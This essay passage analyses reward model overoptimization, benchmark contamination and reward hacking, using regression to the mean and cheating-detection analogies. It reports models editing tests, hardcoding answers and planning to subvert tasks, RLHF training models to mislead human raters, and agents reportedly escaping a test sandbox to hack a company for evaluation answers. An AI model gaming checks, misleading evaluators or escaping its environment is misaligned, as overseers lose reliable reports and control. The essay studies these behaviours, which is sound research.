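Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed across answers with a variance of 1. Reliability is then 0.5, and the proxy reward has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so

expected proxy reward of the winner = 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6

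expected gold reward of the winner = 0.5 × 4.6 = 2.3

Half of the apparent gain is luck. With n = 60,000, the proxy score would be about 6.0 and the gold reward about 3.0. The shortfall has grown from 2.3 to 3.0, but the gold reward has grown too, and under these assumptions it always will. Regression to the mean of this kind can explain why the gold reward rises less than the proxy score, but it can't explain any fall in the gold reward. Gao and colleagues prove the same relationship and also conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or something besides regression is involved.

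In this model, both rewards rise roughly linearly with d, because the best of n normal draws grows about as fast as the square root of log n. Noise makes the gold line less steep without bending it, so the slope seems to be a natural measure of regression and the bend a measure of everything else. If that reading is right, effects other than regression greatly reduce the gold reward before it visibly declines. At the peak of the best-of-n curve, the straight line alone would have reached α²/2β, twice the actual height.

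But the difference between the two slopes is a doubtful measure of regression. The proxy rewards in the experiment were not quite linear in d, and Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for them. They had also rescaled each proxy so that it best predicted the gold model's preferences on held-out comparisons. Rescaling has much the same effect as Kelley's formula, which shrinks a score according to its reliability. In the worked example, it would cut the winner's proxy reward from 4.6 to about 2.3, which would close the gap. If a gap remains after rescaling, ordinary regression probably isn't the main reason.

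### Could rare, enormous errors cause the fall?

The noise may not be normal. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors that are independent of quality but heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are sufficiently heavier-tailed than quality, the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold eventually returns to the starting model's average as the threshold rises. Moderately high scores are still evidence of a good answer, but the most extreme scores come almost entirely from huge errors, as with power-law noise in school scores.

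Gold reward would then rise at first and fall back later, much like the curves in the experiment, through chance and selection alone. This doesn't happen when the errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that in that case, if quality has no upper limit, optimizing the proxy hard enough makes expected quality as high as you like.

They also show that a KL penalty gives little protection against heavy tails. Suppose one answer in a million gets an absurd score of 1,000, and a model gives that answer 1 percent of the time but otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by about 10, although 99 percent of its answers are no better. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, less than half the divergence from choosing the better of two answers.

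Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such tails. They scored 16,000 short answers from one chat model with Starling, an open reward model, and the scores looked close to normal. Scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. They also used a search algorithm to try to find strings with extreme scores. A model that used the highest-scoring string 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

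This is fairly good evidence against heavy tails, at least for best-of-n. With n = 1,000, the winner is typically in the top thousandth of answers, and a sample of 16,000 contains enough of those to show whether the tail is unusually thick. The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning, which can reach answers that sampling would never find. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and the reward models in the 2022 experiment may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Still, Kwa and colleagues think the more likely explanation for the fall is that errors are not independent of quality.

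### A floor that independent errors can't break

Independent errors can cancel the benefit of selection, but whatever their distribution, they can't make the selected answers worse on average than the starting model's.

Take an answer of quality v competing against n − 1 others, the best of which has a proxy reward of m. It wins if its error is larger than m − v. A better answer needs a smaller error to win, so its chance of winning is at least as high. If s(v) is the chance of winning at quality v, averaged over the possible competitors, then

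average quality of winners − average quality of all answers = Cov(v, s(v)) / average of s(v)

Since s(v) never falls as v rises, the covariance can't be negative. Similarly, luck that affects good and bad schools alike could fill an honors list with schools that are no better than average, but not with schools that are worse than average.

If gold reward under best-of-n fell below its starting value, errors would have to depend on quality, and regression to the mean could not explain the fall under any assumption about tails. The fitted curves do eventually go below zero, and Gao and colleagues note that they imply an unlimited loss, but this is an extrapolation. The best-of-n curve crosses zero at twice the distance of its peak, and n = 60,000 corresponds to d = 3.2, so the curve would have to peak by about n = 32 to return to zero by n = 60,000. In their discussion, neither Gao and colleagues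 nor Stiennon and colleagues report how their most heavily optimized models compared with the starting model. A fall from the peak is enough to rule out normal independent noise, but not heavy-tailed independent noise.

The test is less conclusive for reinforcement learning. The argument covers any method that reweights the starting model's answers in favor of higher scores, but real training may also damage the model in ways unrelated to the reward. If quality fell below the starting level, that wouldn't necessarily mean the reward model's errors caused the drop.

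*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the failure of best-of-n as a winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction overpays because the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated most. It lists four possible paths for true reward: a steady rise, a rise then a fall, a fall then a recovery, and an immediate decline. Independent errors allow only the first two, because the others begin by falling below the starting level, which can't happen when errors are independent.

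### When bad answers have noisier scores

Math and programming problems show more clearly how errors depend on quality, because a computer can check the answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. With independent errors the two spreads would be equal. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy rises at first and then falls toward zero, far below the starting model's accuracy. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

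n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²)

If the means are 1.5 apart and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, this gives n ≈ 90.

Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, using six reward models. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, which isn't very surprising, since there are many more ways to be wrong than right. In some settings accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while in others it improved slowly or leveled off.

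Many small schools also ranked at the top in North Carolina because their scores were noisier. If small schools had been worse on average, a short enough list of winners would have been full of bad schools.

Whether to call this regression to the mean is partly a matter of definition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. Quality is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores answers perfectly unless their quality is within one standard deviation of the mean, in which case it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with lucky errors, so the average quality of the top-scoring answers returns to zero. Their scores contain a lot of luck, as in ordinary regression to the mean, but Kelley's formula with a single reliability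 would badly overestimate their quality.

If the formula used a separate reliability for each kind of answer, it would shrink the noisy scores more and might rank better answers first. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a similar method. It trains a small predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, treats a poor prediction as a sign that an answer is unfamiliar, and lowers that answer's score. As n grew, the performance of standard best-of-n rose and then fell, while the corrected version kept improving. This result supports the view that unfamiliar answers cause the decline, but it doesn't show whether the reward model's scores for those answers are merely noisier or systematically too high, because the penalty would help in either case.

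Dependence between errors and quality isn't enough by itself to produce a downturn. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider a gold reward with variance a and an error with variance b and covariance c with the gold reward. If the two are jointly normal with mean zero and a is larger than b, then for a high threshold m

expected gold reward of answers that score above m ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

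With a = 1 and b = 0.64, the fraction is 0.61 if the covariance is zero, 0.58 if it is 0.3 and 0.67 if it is −0.3. The covariance changes the slope of the line a little, and gold reward still rises without limit. If the errors varied more than quality did, a strong negative covariance could make the slope negative, but then gold reward would fall from the start. Gold reward can't rise and then fall, because the line is straight. Averaging over many prompts wouldn't change this, since the expected gold reward for every prompt would change in proportion to the same function of n.

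Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors that are largest for bad answers. As the threshold rises, gold reward falls well below the starting average, to its lowest possible value. They prove that such a collapse is possible, but not that any reward model behaves this way.

In the normally distributed case, the correlation between proxy and gold reward among the remaining answers goes to zero as the threshold rises, even though the average quality of those answers keeps improving. Checking a reward model only on its top answers can therefore be misleading, because a model that can't rank those answers may still be useful for selecting good ones.

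### Selecting answers and training the model

Best-of-n doesn't change the language model, so the model can't learn to exploit the proxy. Gold reward still rises and then falls as n increases, so overoptimization doesn't require learned exploitation. Best-of-n is like awarding prizes for last year's test scores, when it is too late for teachers to change how they taught.

Comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, could show whether training makes overoptimization worse. The two methods look very different at the same KL divergence, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model before gold reward peaks. But Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare them, since a model can change a great deal in ways that affect neither reward.

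Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when compared at the same proxy reward. In the 2022 experiment, reinforcement learning at first gave a lower gold reward than best-of-n for the same proxy reward, but later reached a higher peak. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues found that human judges rated summaries from the two methods about equally good when their average proxy rewards were equal. If reinforcement learning had added a lot of gaming, its answers should have been clearly worse in this comparison. Gao and colleagues caution that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy on purpose, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

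Two other checks also suggest that the proxy is the source of the problem. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold reward at a given divergence and had about the same effect as stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings.

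If Gao and colleagues are right about α and β, retraining the proxy on fresh answers should reduce only the loss from the β term. They calculate that splitting a run into k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, would add βd × log k to the final gold reward. The α term, including any loss from ordinary regression, would stay the same. The calculation assumes that α and β don't change between stages and that the distances add up.

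A good fit to the curve is weak evidence for any particular account of its cause, because very different processes seem to produce nearly the same curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4 as the judge, they found the same hump. When they allowed the model to move far from its starting point, it often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well, and a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well.

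### How much improvement the labels can support

Regression to the mean may still limit how high the peak can be, because a proxy trained on few comparisons has more error. Gao and colleagues saw that more data helped but found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

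√min(log M, K)

The theory treats the task as choosing among answers whose quality is drawn at random from a normal distribution, with comparisons as the only information about which answers are good. With M comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among about √(2M) answers and pick the best. With 600 comparisons, the developer can choose from about 35 answers, the best of which is on average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. With 300,000, the developer can choose from about 775, and the best is on average about 3.2 above. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the quality of the chosen answer by roughly one standard deviation. No method can do much better, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers.

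To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for the square root of M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0 percent, so the results for that proxy don't show which of the two is right, but results for two larger proxies favored the square root of log M. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough randomness to the labels to change about a third of them.

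These results suggest that selection on limited, noisy information should make the peak grow very slowly, but they don't explain the fall after the peak. The theory assumes an ideal proxy, which scores each answer by its expected quality given all the comparisons. This is Kelley's formula in its most general form. Such a score already includes the right amount of shrinkage, so it doesn't disappoint on average, and expected gold reward always equals expected proxy reward. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings almost no gain but does no harm. Real proxies do get overoptimized, so they must fall short of this ideal in some way that the theory leaves out. The experiments also used no human labels and no actual reinforcement learning, only a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates it.

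Aouad and colleagues could find each peak because they had the gold model. A developer who has only the proxy sees a score that keeps rising. Yano and colleagues offer a partial solution for problems with checkable answers. Their method fits two normal curves to the proxy's scores for a problem, assumes that the curve with the higher mean belongs to the right answers, and stops sampling when the formula suggests that more samples would start to favor wrong answers. On problems where accuracy would otherwise have fallen, stopping early gave better results with fewer samples. The proxy's scores alone can't confirm the assumption that right answers score higher on average.

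## Do retests and independent audits work on reward models?

A pupil's luck changes on a second version of a test, so a first score inflated by luck tends to fall. A reward model, however, gives the same answer the same score each time, with the same error. To retest a high-scoring answer, a developer has to retrain the reward model or ask people for new preference labels.

The errors that count as noise depend on which step the developer repeats. Errors come from pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text), from the final training on preferences (fine-tuning), from individual labelers' mistakes, and from biases that most labelers share.

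| Second measurement | Errors that change | Errors that stay |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward model | None | All |
| Same labels, new fine-tuning run | Those due to random starting values and the order of the data | Those due to pretraining and the labels |
| Same labels, new pretraining and fine-tuning | Those due to either training run | Those due to the labels or the general method |
| New labels for similar answers | Individual labelers' slips | Labelers' shared biases, and errors on unfamiliar answers |
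| New labels for the optimized answers | Labelers' slips, and many errors on answers that used to be unfamiliar | Labelers' shared biases |

### Rescoring the winners

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the retests in the second and third rows in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences, producing 25 reward models. On ordinary comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

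Next, one model picked the best of 64 summaries, and the others scored the winner. An average summary scored 0.67. The model that picked the winner gave it 2.88, models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning gave it 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. So 11 percent of the winner's apparent gain over an average summary disappeared when only the fine-tuning changed, and 24 percent when the pretraining changed too.

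The surviving share hardly depends on how many summaries the model chose from. With different pretraining, it was 76 percent for both the better of two summaries and the best of 64. For two smaller sizes of reward model, it fell slightly, from 83 to 80 percent and from 76 to 74 percent. Kelley's formula predicts a constant share like this, so the errors that retraining reveals look like ordinary regression to the mean. But we can't conclude that the surviving 76 percent is real quality, because all 25 models learned from the same labels.

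Reinforcement learning made the reward models agree less on how to rank the language model's answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak. This is some evidence that the language model was exploiting one reward model's particular mistakes, but correlations also shrink when all the answers are of similar quality, as they may be after training.

Bai and colleagues (2022) ran a retest by splitting their preference labels in half and training a reward model on each half. They used one to train a chatbot and the other to check the results, and the two scores diverged as training continued. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this gap may understate the problem, because both reward models started from the same pretraining data.

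### Averaging several reward models

If retraining exposes errors, a developer can train several reward models in advance, called an ensemble, and optimize against their combined score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels with different seeds, using a larger model as the gold standard. They tried combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

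With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30 percent higher than that of single reward models. When the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong, the advantage grew to about 75 percent. Ensembles that used the lowest score or the penalized average showed no overoptimization, while those that used the plain average did when labels were noisy. These percentages compare results at the largest n, where a single model's gold reward may already have fallen from its peak. A developer who could stop at that peak would gain less from an ensemble.

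In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after using human preferences. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the starting model. The rate was 85.3 percent with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90.0 percent with an ensemble that didn't. The smallest reward models still failed under reinforcement learning. When they weakened the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01, the score from the larger model fell from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single reward model and from −0.34 to −0.82 with five separately pretrained ones.

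The ensembles failed because their members made some of the same mistakes. In the dialogue data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half the answers did. In another task, summaries doubled in length. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

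A standard formula shows how shared errors limit the benefit of averaging. If J reward models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, then

effective number of independent models = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth only 2.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, averaging n reward models shrinks the gap to the ideal result in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of models would halve it. This can hold only if the errors average out across models, and the lists and long summaries suggest that some don't.

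*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal the error its models share. Each model's score can be written as quality plus error, so adding any amount to an answer's quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Suppose five reward models each give long answers two extra points. Either long answers really are two points better or all five models overrate them by two points, and no analysis of the scores can show which. Finding out requires outside evidence about quality, as with a school audit.

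*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on school math using several evaluators at once. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising. Because a computer can check the answers to school math problems, accuracy could be measured independently of the evaluators.

### Are other AI judges independent?

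A developer might look for outside evidence by asking chatbots from other companies to judge the answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the task. But this comparison favors people, because a mistake that most of them make counts as the right answer.

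Better judges may be even less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges built from small open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were equivalent to only 1.4, although each was 91 to 93 percent accurate. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Google models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found higher correlations among accurate models, but found that sharing a developer mattered too.

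Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. If a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. If 3 percent of labels were wrong and the judges otherwise erred independently 5 percent of the time, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by flipping up to 10 percent of labels at random, which barely changed the correlation. But they used the ten weaker judges, which were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. A few bad labels matter much more for judges that are wrong on only 8 percent.

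The same ambiguity affects *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which found that two kinds of automated judge made errors in the same places. Shared training, unwritten conventions and disagreement among the human raters could all have contributed, and the data were not enough to tell these causes apart.

Afrin and Shihab show that any imperfect audit has this effect. If the audit's own score contains an error, subtracting it from every judge's score makes the judges appear to share that error. They suggest using two audits. Let r be the judges' average score, e its error, and q₁ and q₂ the two audit scores. If the audits' errors are independent of each other and of e, and any constant offset is removed, then

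Cov(r − q₁, r − q₂) = Var(e)

The audits' errors drop out for the same reason that noise drops out of the covariance between two parallel tests, but two such audits are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two AI judges from different families, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, which have no answer key, the judges tended to disagree about which answers were better.

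### New labels and human judgment

Collecting labels on the optimized answers gives the reward model examples of the kind of answer it has been misjudging. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated this process for four rounds, with labels from a large reward model instead of people. Overoptimization decreased, but most methods improved little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

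Repeatedly retraining a reward model helps fix its errors but doesn't reliably show what caused them. Reward models trained on the labels from every round did much better than those trained only on the latest round, so some of the improvement may have come from having more data, which reduces noise, rather than from covering unfamiliar answers. Gao and colleagues had predicted that repeated retraining would leave regressional losses unchanged, and testing that prediction would require holding the amount of data constant.

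A developer could separate the causes by scoring the same winning answers with two new reward models, one trained on new labels for ordinary answers and the other on the same number of labels for optimized answers. Suppose the gain is 10 points under the original reward model, 7 under the first new model and 3 under the second. About 3 points were luck specific to the original labels and training run. Another 4 came from scoring errors on unfamiliar answers, which the first new model also made because it too was trained on ordinary answers. The labelers' judgments support the remaining 3 points.

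Having people judge the winning answers directly is the closest equivalent of an independent audit. If labelers compare new optimized answers with answers from the starting model, and nobody uses their judgments for selection or training, neither random nor systematic errors in the reward model's scores can affect the result. Coste and colleagues report that annotators typically agree with each other only 60 to 75 percent of the time, but the noise in individual judgments averages out over enough answers.

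However, the analyst has to count each answer once, no matter how many judges vote on it. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, when ten AI judges each voted on 100 pairs of answers, a test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79 percent of samples. Treating each pair as one observation reduced this to 52 percent. Human panels can have the same problem, because several people may fall for the same misleading answer.

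Averaging doesn't remove biases that most people share. If labelers prefer confident answers, even wrong ones, the reward model will learn that preference, and a new group of labelers will confirm it. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems whose correct solutions were known. Training on human preferences made the answers more convincing but not more often correct, so a new panel working under the same time limit would have reported an improvement. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

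The audit therefore needs a different kind of evidence from the labels, such as running a program, checking a source or giving an expert much more time. In a small example from Eisenstein and colleagues' study, a large reward model trained on the same preferences detected less overoptimization than did a general chatbot that had not been trained on them. The chatbot can also be wrong, but it was less likely to have learned the same mistakes.

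### Benchmark scores

Developers also choose and tune AI models using benchmark scores, and researchers have already applied retests and audits to those scores. One such benchmark is GSM8K, a public set of school math problems that models might have seen in training. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote more than a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private. They matched the two sets on features such as the number of steps and how often people solved the problems.

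In the final version of the study, accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems. The leading models' accuracy fell very little, which suggests that the new problems weren't simply harder. These models serve the same purpose as the honest control classrooms in Chicago.

Chance explains little of the largest drop. A model that solves 80 percent of about 1,200 problems has a standard error of a little over 1 point on each test, or about 1.6 points on the difference. Picking the largest of many drops exaggerates the decline, but among 50 models with no real decline, the largest drop would average only about 3.6 points. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word also tended to fall further, which chance wouldn't explain. So the design can separate regression from adaptation to the test. It is less able to tell memorized problems from heavy practice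 on similar ones, which is closer to a teacher's drilling.

Selection plays a larger part in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and their votes determine a public ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4.

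Publishing the best of 27 inflates the score even if all 27 are equally good. With 3,000 votes each against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the winner would be rated about 13 points too high. A rating based only on new votes would lose this excess through regression to the mean. If the old votes stayed in the average, 27,000 new ones would reduce the excess to just over one point.

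The site's operators made a similar argument in their reply. They said that any developer could test versions before release, that they had published this policy, and that votes after release correct for a lucky start. They also saw nothing wrong with helping developers find the version visitors like best.

Their argument about luck is sound, but it doesn't cover adaptation. The 27 versions probably differed in how well they pleased visitors, and a version that flatters them or formats its answers attractively will keep winning new votes. Continued voting is a retest on the same measure, so an audit would need a different measure of quality. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that training on data from the site could more than double a model's win rate on a test of similar questions. The experiment didn't measure how much such adaptation contributed to any company's ranking.

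The Meta entry that ranked near the top of the leaderboard in April 2025 was an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version the public could download ranked far lower. Regression to the mean can't explain most of that difference, because the two entries were different models.

Another problem with SWE-bench Verified is that some of its answer keys are wrong. The benchmark contains 500 real software problems, and a model solves one if its changes pass a set of automatic tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI declared the benchmark no longer useful, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

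OpenAI audited 138 of a benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that one of its models often failed, and found faulty tests in about 59 percent of them. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that a good model often fails are more likely to have faulty tests. Even so, at least 16 percent of all 500 problems had faulty tests.

Neither fault is regression to the mean, since running the same tests again would reproduce both. Exposure in training raises scores, while faulty tests lower them. OpenAI's audit shows that both exist, but not how many points each adds or removes. A model that remembers the original solution may pass a test that rejects other correct solutions, so correcting the tests could narrow the gap between models that memorized the problems and models that solved them. To measure the effect of exposure, researchers would need new problems of equal difficulty,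 as in GSM1k, with tests that accept every correct solution.

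## Do answer-pattern tests and incentive comparisons work on AI training?

A retest or an audit can show that an AI system's score is too high without showing how it got that way. Investigators of schools and hospitals also looked for traces of tampering in the records and compared groups that faced different incentives. AI developers can do both. Unlike economists, they can also plant a loophole and see which models use it, or train the same model twice with different rewards.

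### What "strategic" means for a model

A teacher who alters answer sheets does it knowingly, but an AI system's score can be inflated in less deliberate ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model doesn't change at all, and the developer ends up picking answers that the reward model overrates. Reinforcement learning can also give a model a habit, such as putting lists in its answers, because answers with lists earned more reward. This can happen without the model having any information about the reward model. A model can also work out how the grader operates and plan around it, which is the closest match to a cheating teacher.

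Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for this kind of planning, but later models are capable of it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* examined a leading model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and often found explicit plans to subvert the task. In one OpenAI transcript, a model told not to write code considers doing so anyway because nobody could know, then reasons that its code would be visible and decides to comply. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

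A model can write the same code out of habit or as part of a plan. Changing the chance of getting caught may help distinguish the two, because that should change planned behavior but not a simple habit. The result would still be inconclusive, since a model could have learned a habit of behaving well whenever a task looks monitored.

An investigator can decide whether a score is inflated without determining intent. AI researchers use the term reward hacking for getting a high reward without doing the task, and some define it by the agent's actions alone. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) specified before the analysis that a programming agent hacks if it hardcodes an answer or modifies the test files. This definition is broader than score inflation, because an agent that modifies the tests counts as hacking even if its solution is correct and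 its score is therefore not false.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Jacob and Levitt had to estimate how many honest classes would look suspicious by chance. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided most of that problem by setting tasks that an honest model can't pass. It took hard programming puzzles and real software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, then used an AI model to alter the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong, so a function that should return 4 has to return 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both answers.

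The main instructions were to stop if the model found flawed tests, and not to modify the tests, so a pass shows that the model took a shortcut. For the repairs, Zhong and colleagues discarded any task where the known correct solution or the unrepaired program passed the altered tests. The final set had 103 puzzles and 349 repairs, each in both versions.

GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, passed 76 percent of the one-off repairs but only 2.9 percent of the one-off puzzles. It passed 54 percent of the conflicting repairs, compared with 50 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49 percent for OpenAI's o3. Stronger models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

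Luck can't explain these rates, but misunderstanding might explain some of the passes. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified returning the wrong value as "backward compatibility" with older software. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a mistake.

The 76 percent probably overstates the share of GPT-5's ordinary successes that are fake, because most ordinary tasks can be solved honestly. If a model solves 80 of 100 ordinary problems honestly and cheats on 76 percent of the other 20, about 15 of its 95 passes are hacks. Even that may be too many, since models cheated less on the impossible versions of harder repairs, and the problems a model can't solve honestly tend to be harder.

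The models also cheated in different ways on the conflicting repairs. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. They sometimes created an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, or a function that counts how often the tests call it and changes its output accordingly. An investigator who looked only for edited test files would therefore underestimate how often OpenAI's models cheated.

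Newer models vary widely in how often they hack. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic safety document, gives hacking rates of 45.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5 percent for Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems. An instruction not to hack reduced the rates to 37.5 and 20.0 percent, respectively. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a broader test by the AI safety company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra hacked 0.8 percent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent.

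Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. Repeats of one scenario are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of runs. InternetUA gives a rate of 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, which would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points with 25 independent cases. The gap between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra could easily be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for that.

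### Do detectors have an honest comparison group?

Most tasks can be solved, so developers also need to find hacks among ordinary successes. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small model to detect hacks in records of AI agents working at a command line. With its threshold set to falsely flag 5 percent of honest runs, it caught 83 percent of the hacks in a test set of 690 runs. A much larger AI model acting as judge caught 71 percent and cost roughly ten thousand times as much per run.

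The detector has an innocent comparison group, and the researchers, unlike Jacob and Levitt, had labels showing which runs were innocent. In about 2,350 runs, agents with no instruction to hack solved the task properly. In about 2,380 others, agents were told to hack but earned no reward by hacking. Including this second group helps stop the detector from merely detecting the instruction. But about half of the runs in that group earned no reward at all, and some of those may be failed hacks.

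The guilty group is less realistic than Chicago's. Every hack in the data came from an agent told to hack, whereas the Chicago teachers cheated on their own initiative. Another AI model had rewritten the agents' text to remove references to the instruction, and Belenky and colleagues dropped the hacking runs that still contained some, about a third of the total. An agent that hacks without being told to may describe its actions differently or not mention them.

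The detector depends heavily on agents' written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed that reasoning and left only the commands and the computer's output, the share of hacks it caught fell from 83 to 8.5 percent. A version they trained from the start without the reasoning caught 23 percent. Jacob and Levitt, by contrast, had only the pupils' answers, with no explanation from the teachers.

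Even the better figure is weak evidence against any one run. Suppose 100 of 10,000 ordinary runs are hacks. The detector flags 83 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 honest runs, so only about one flagged run in seven is a hack. As in Chicago, the total is easier to estimate than the list of culprits. If c is the share of hacks caught and f is the false-alarm rate, then

share of runs that are hacks = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

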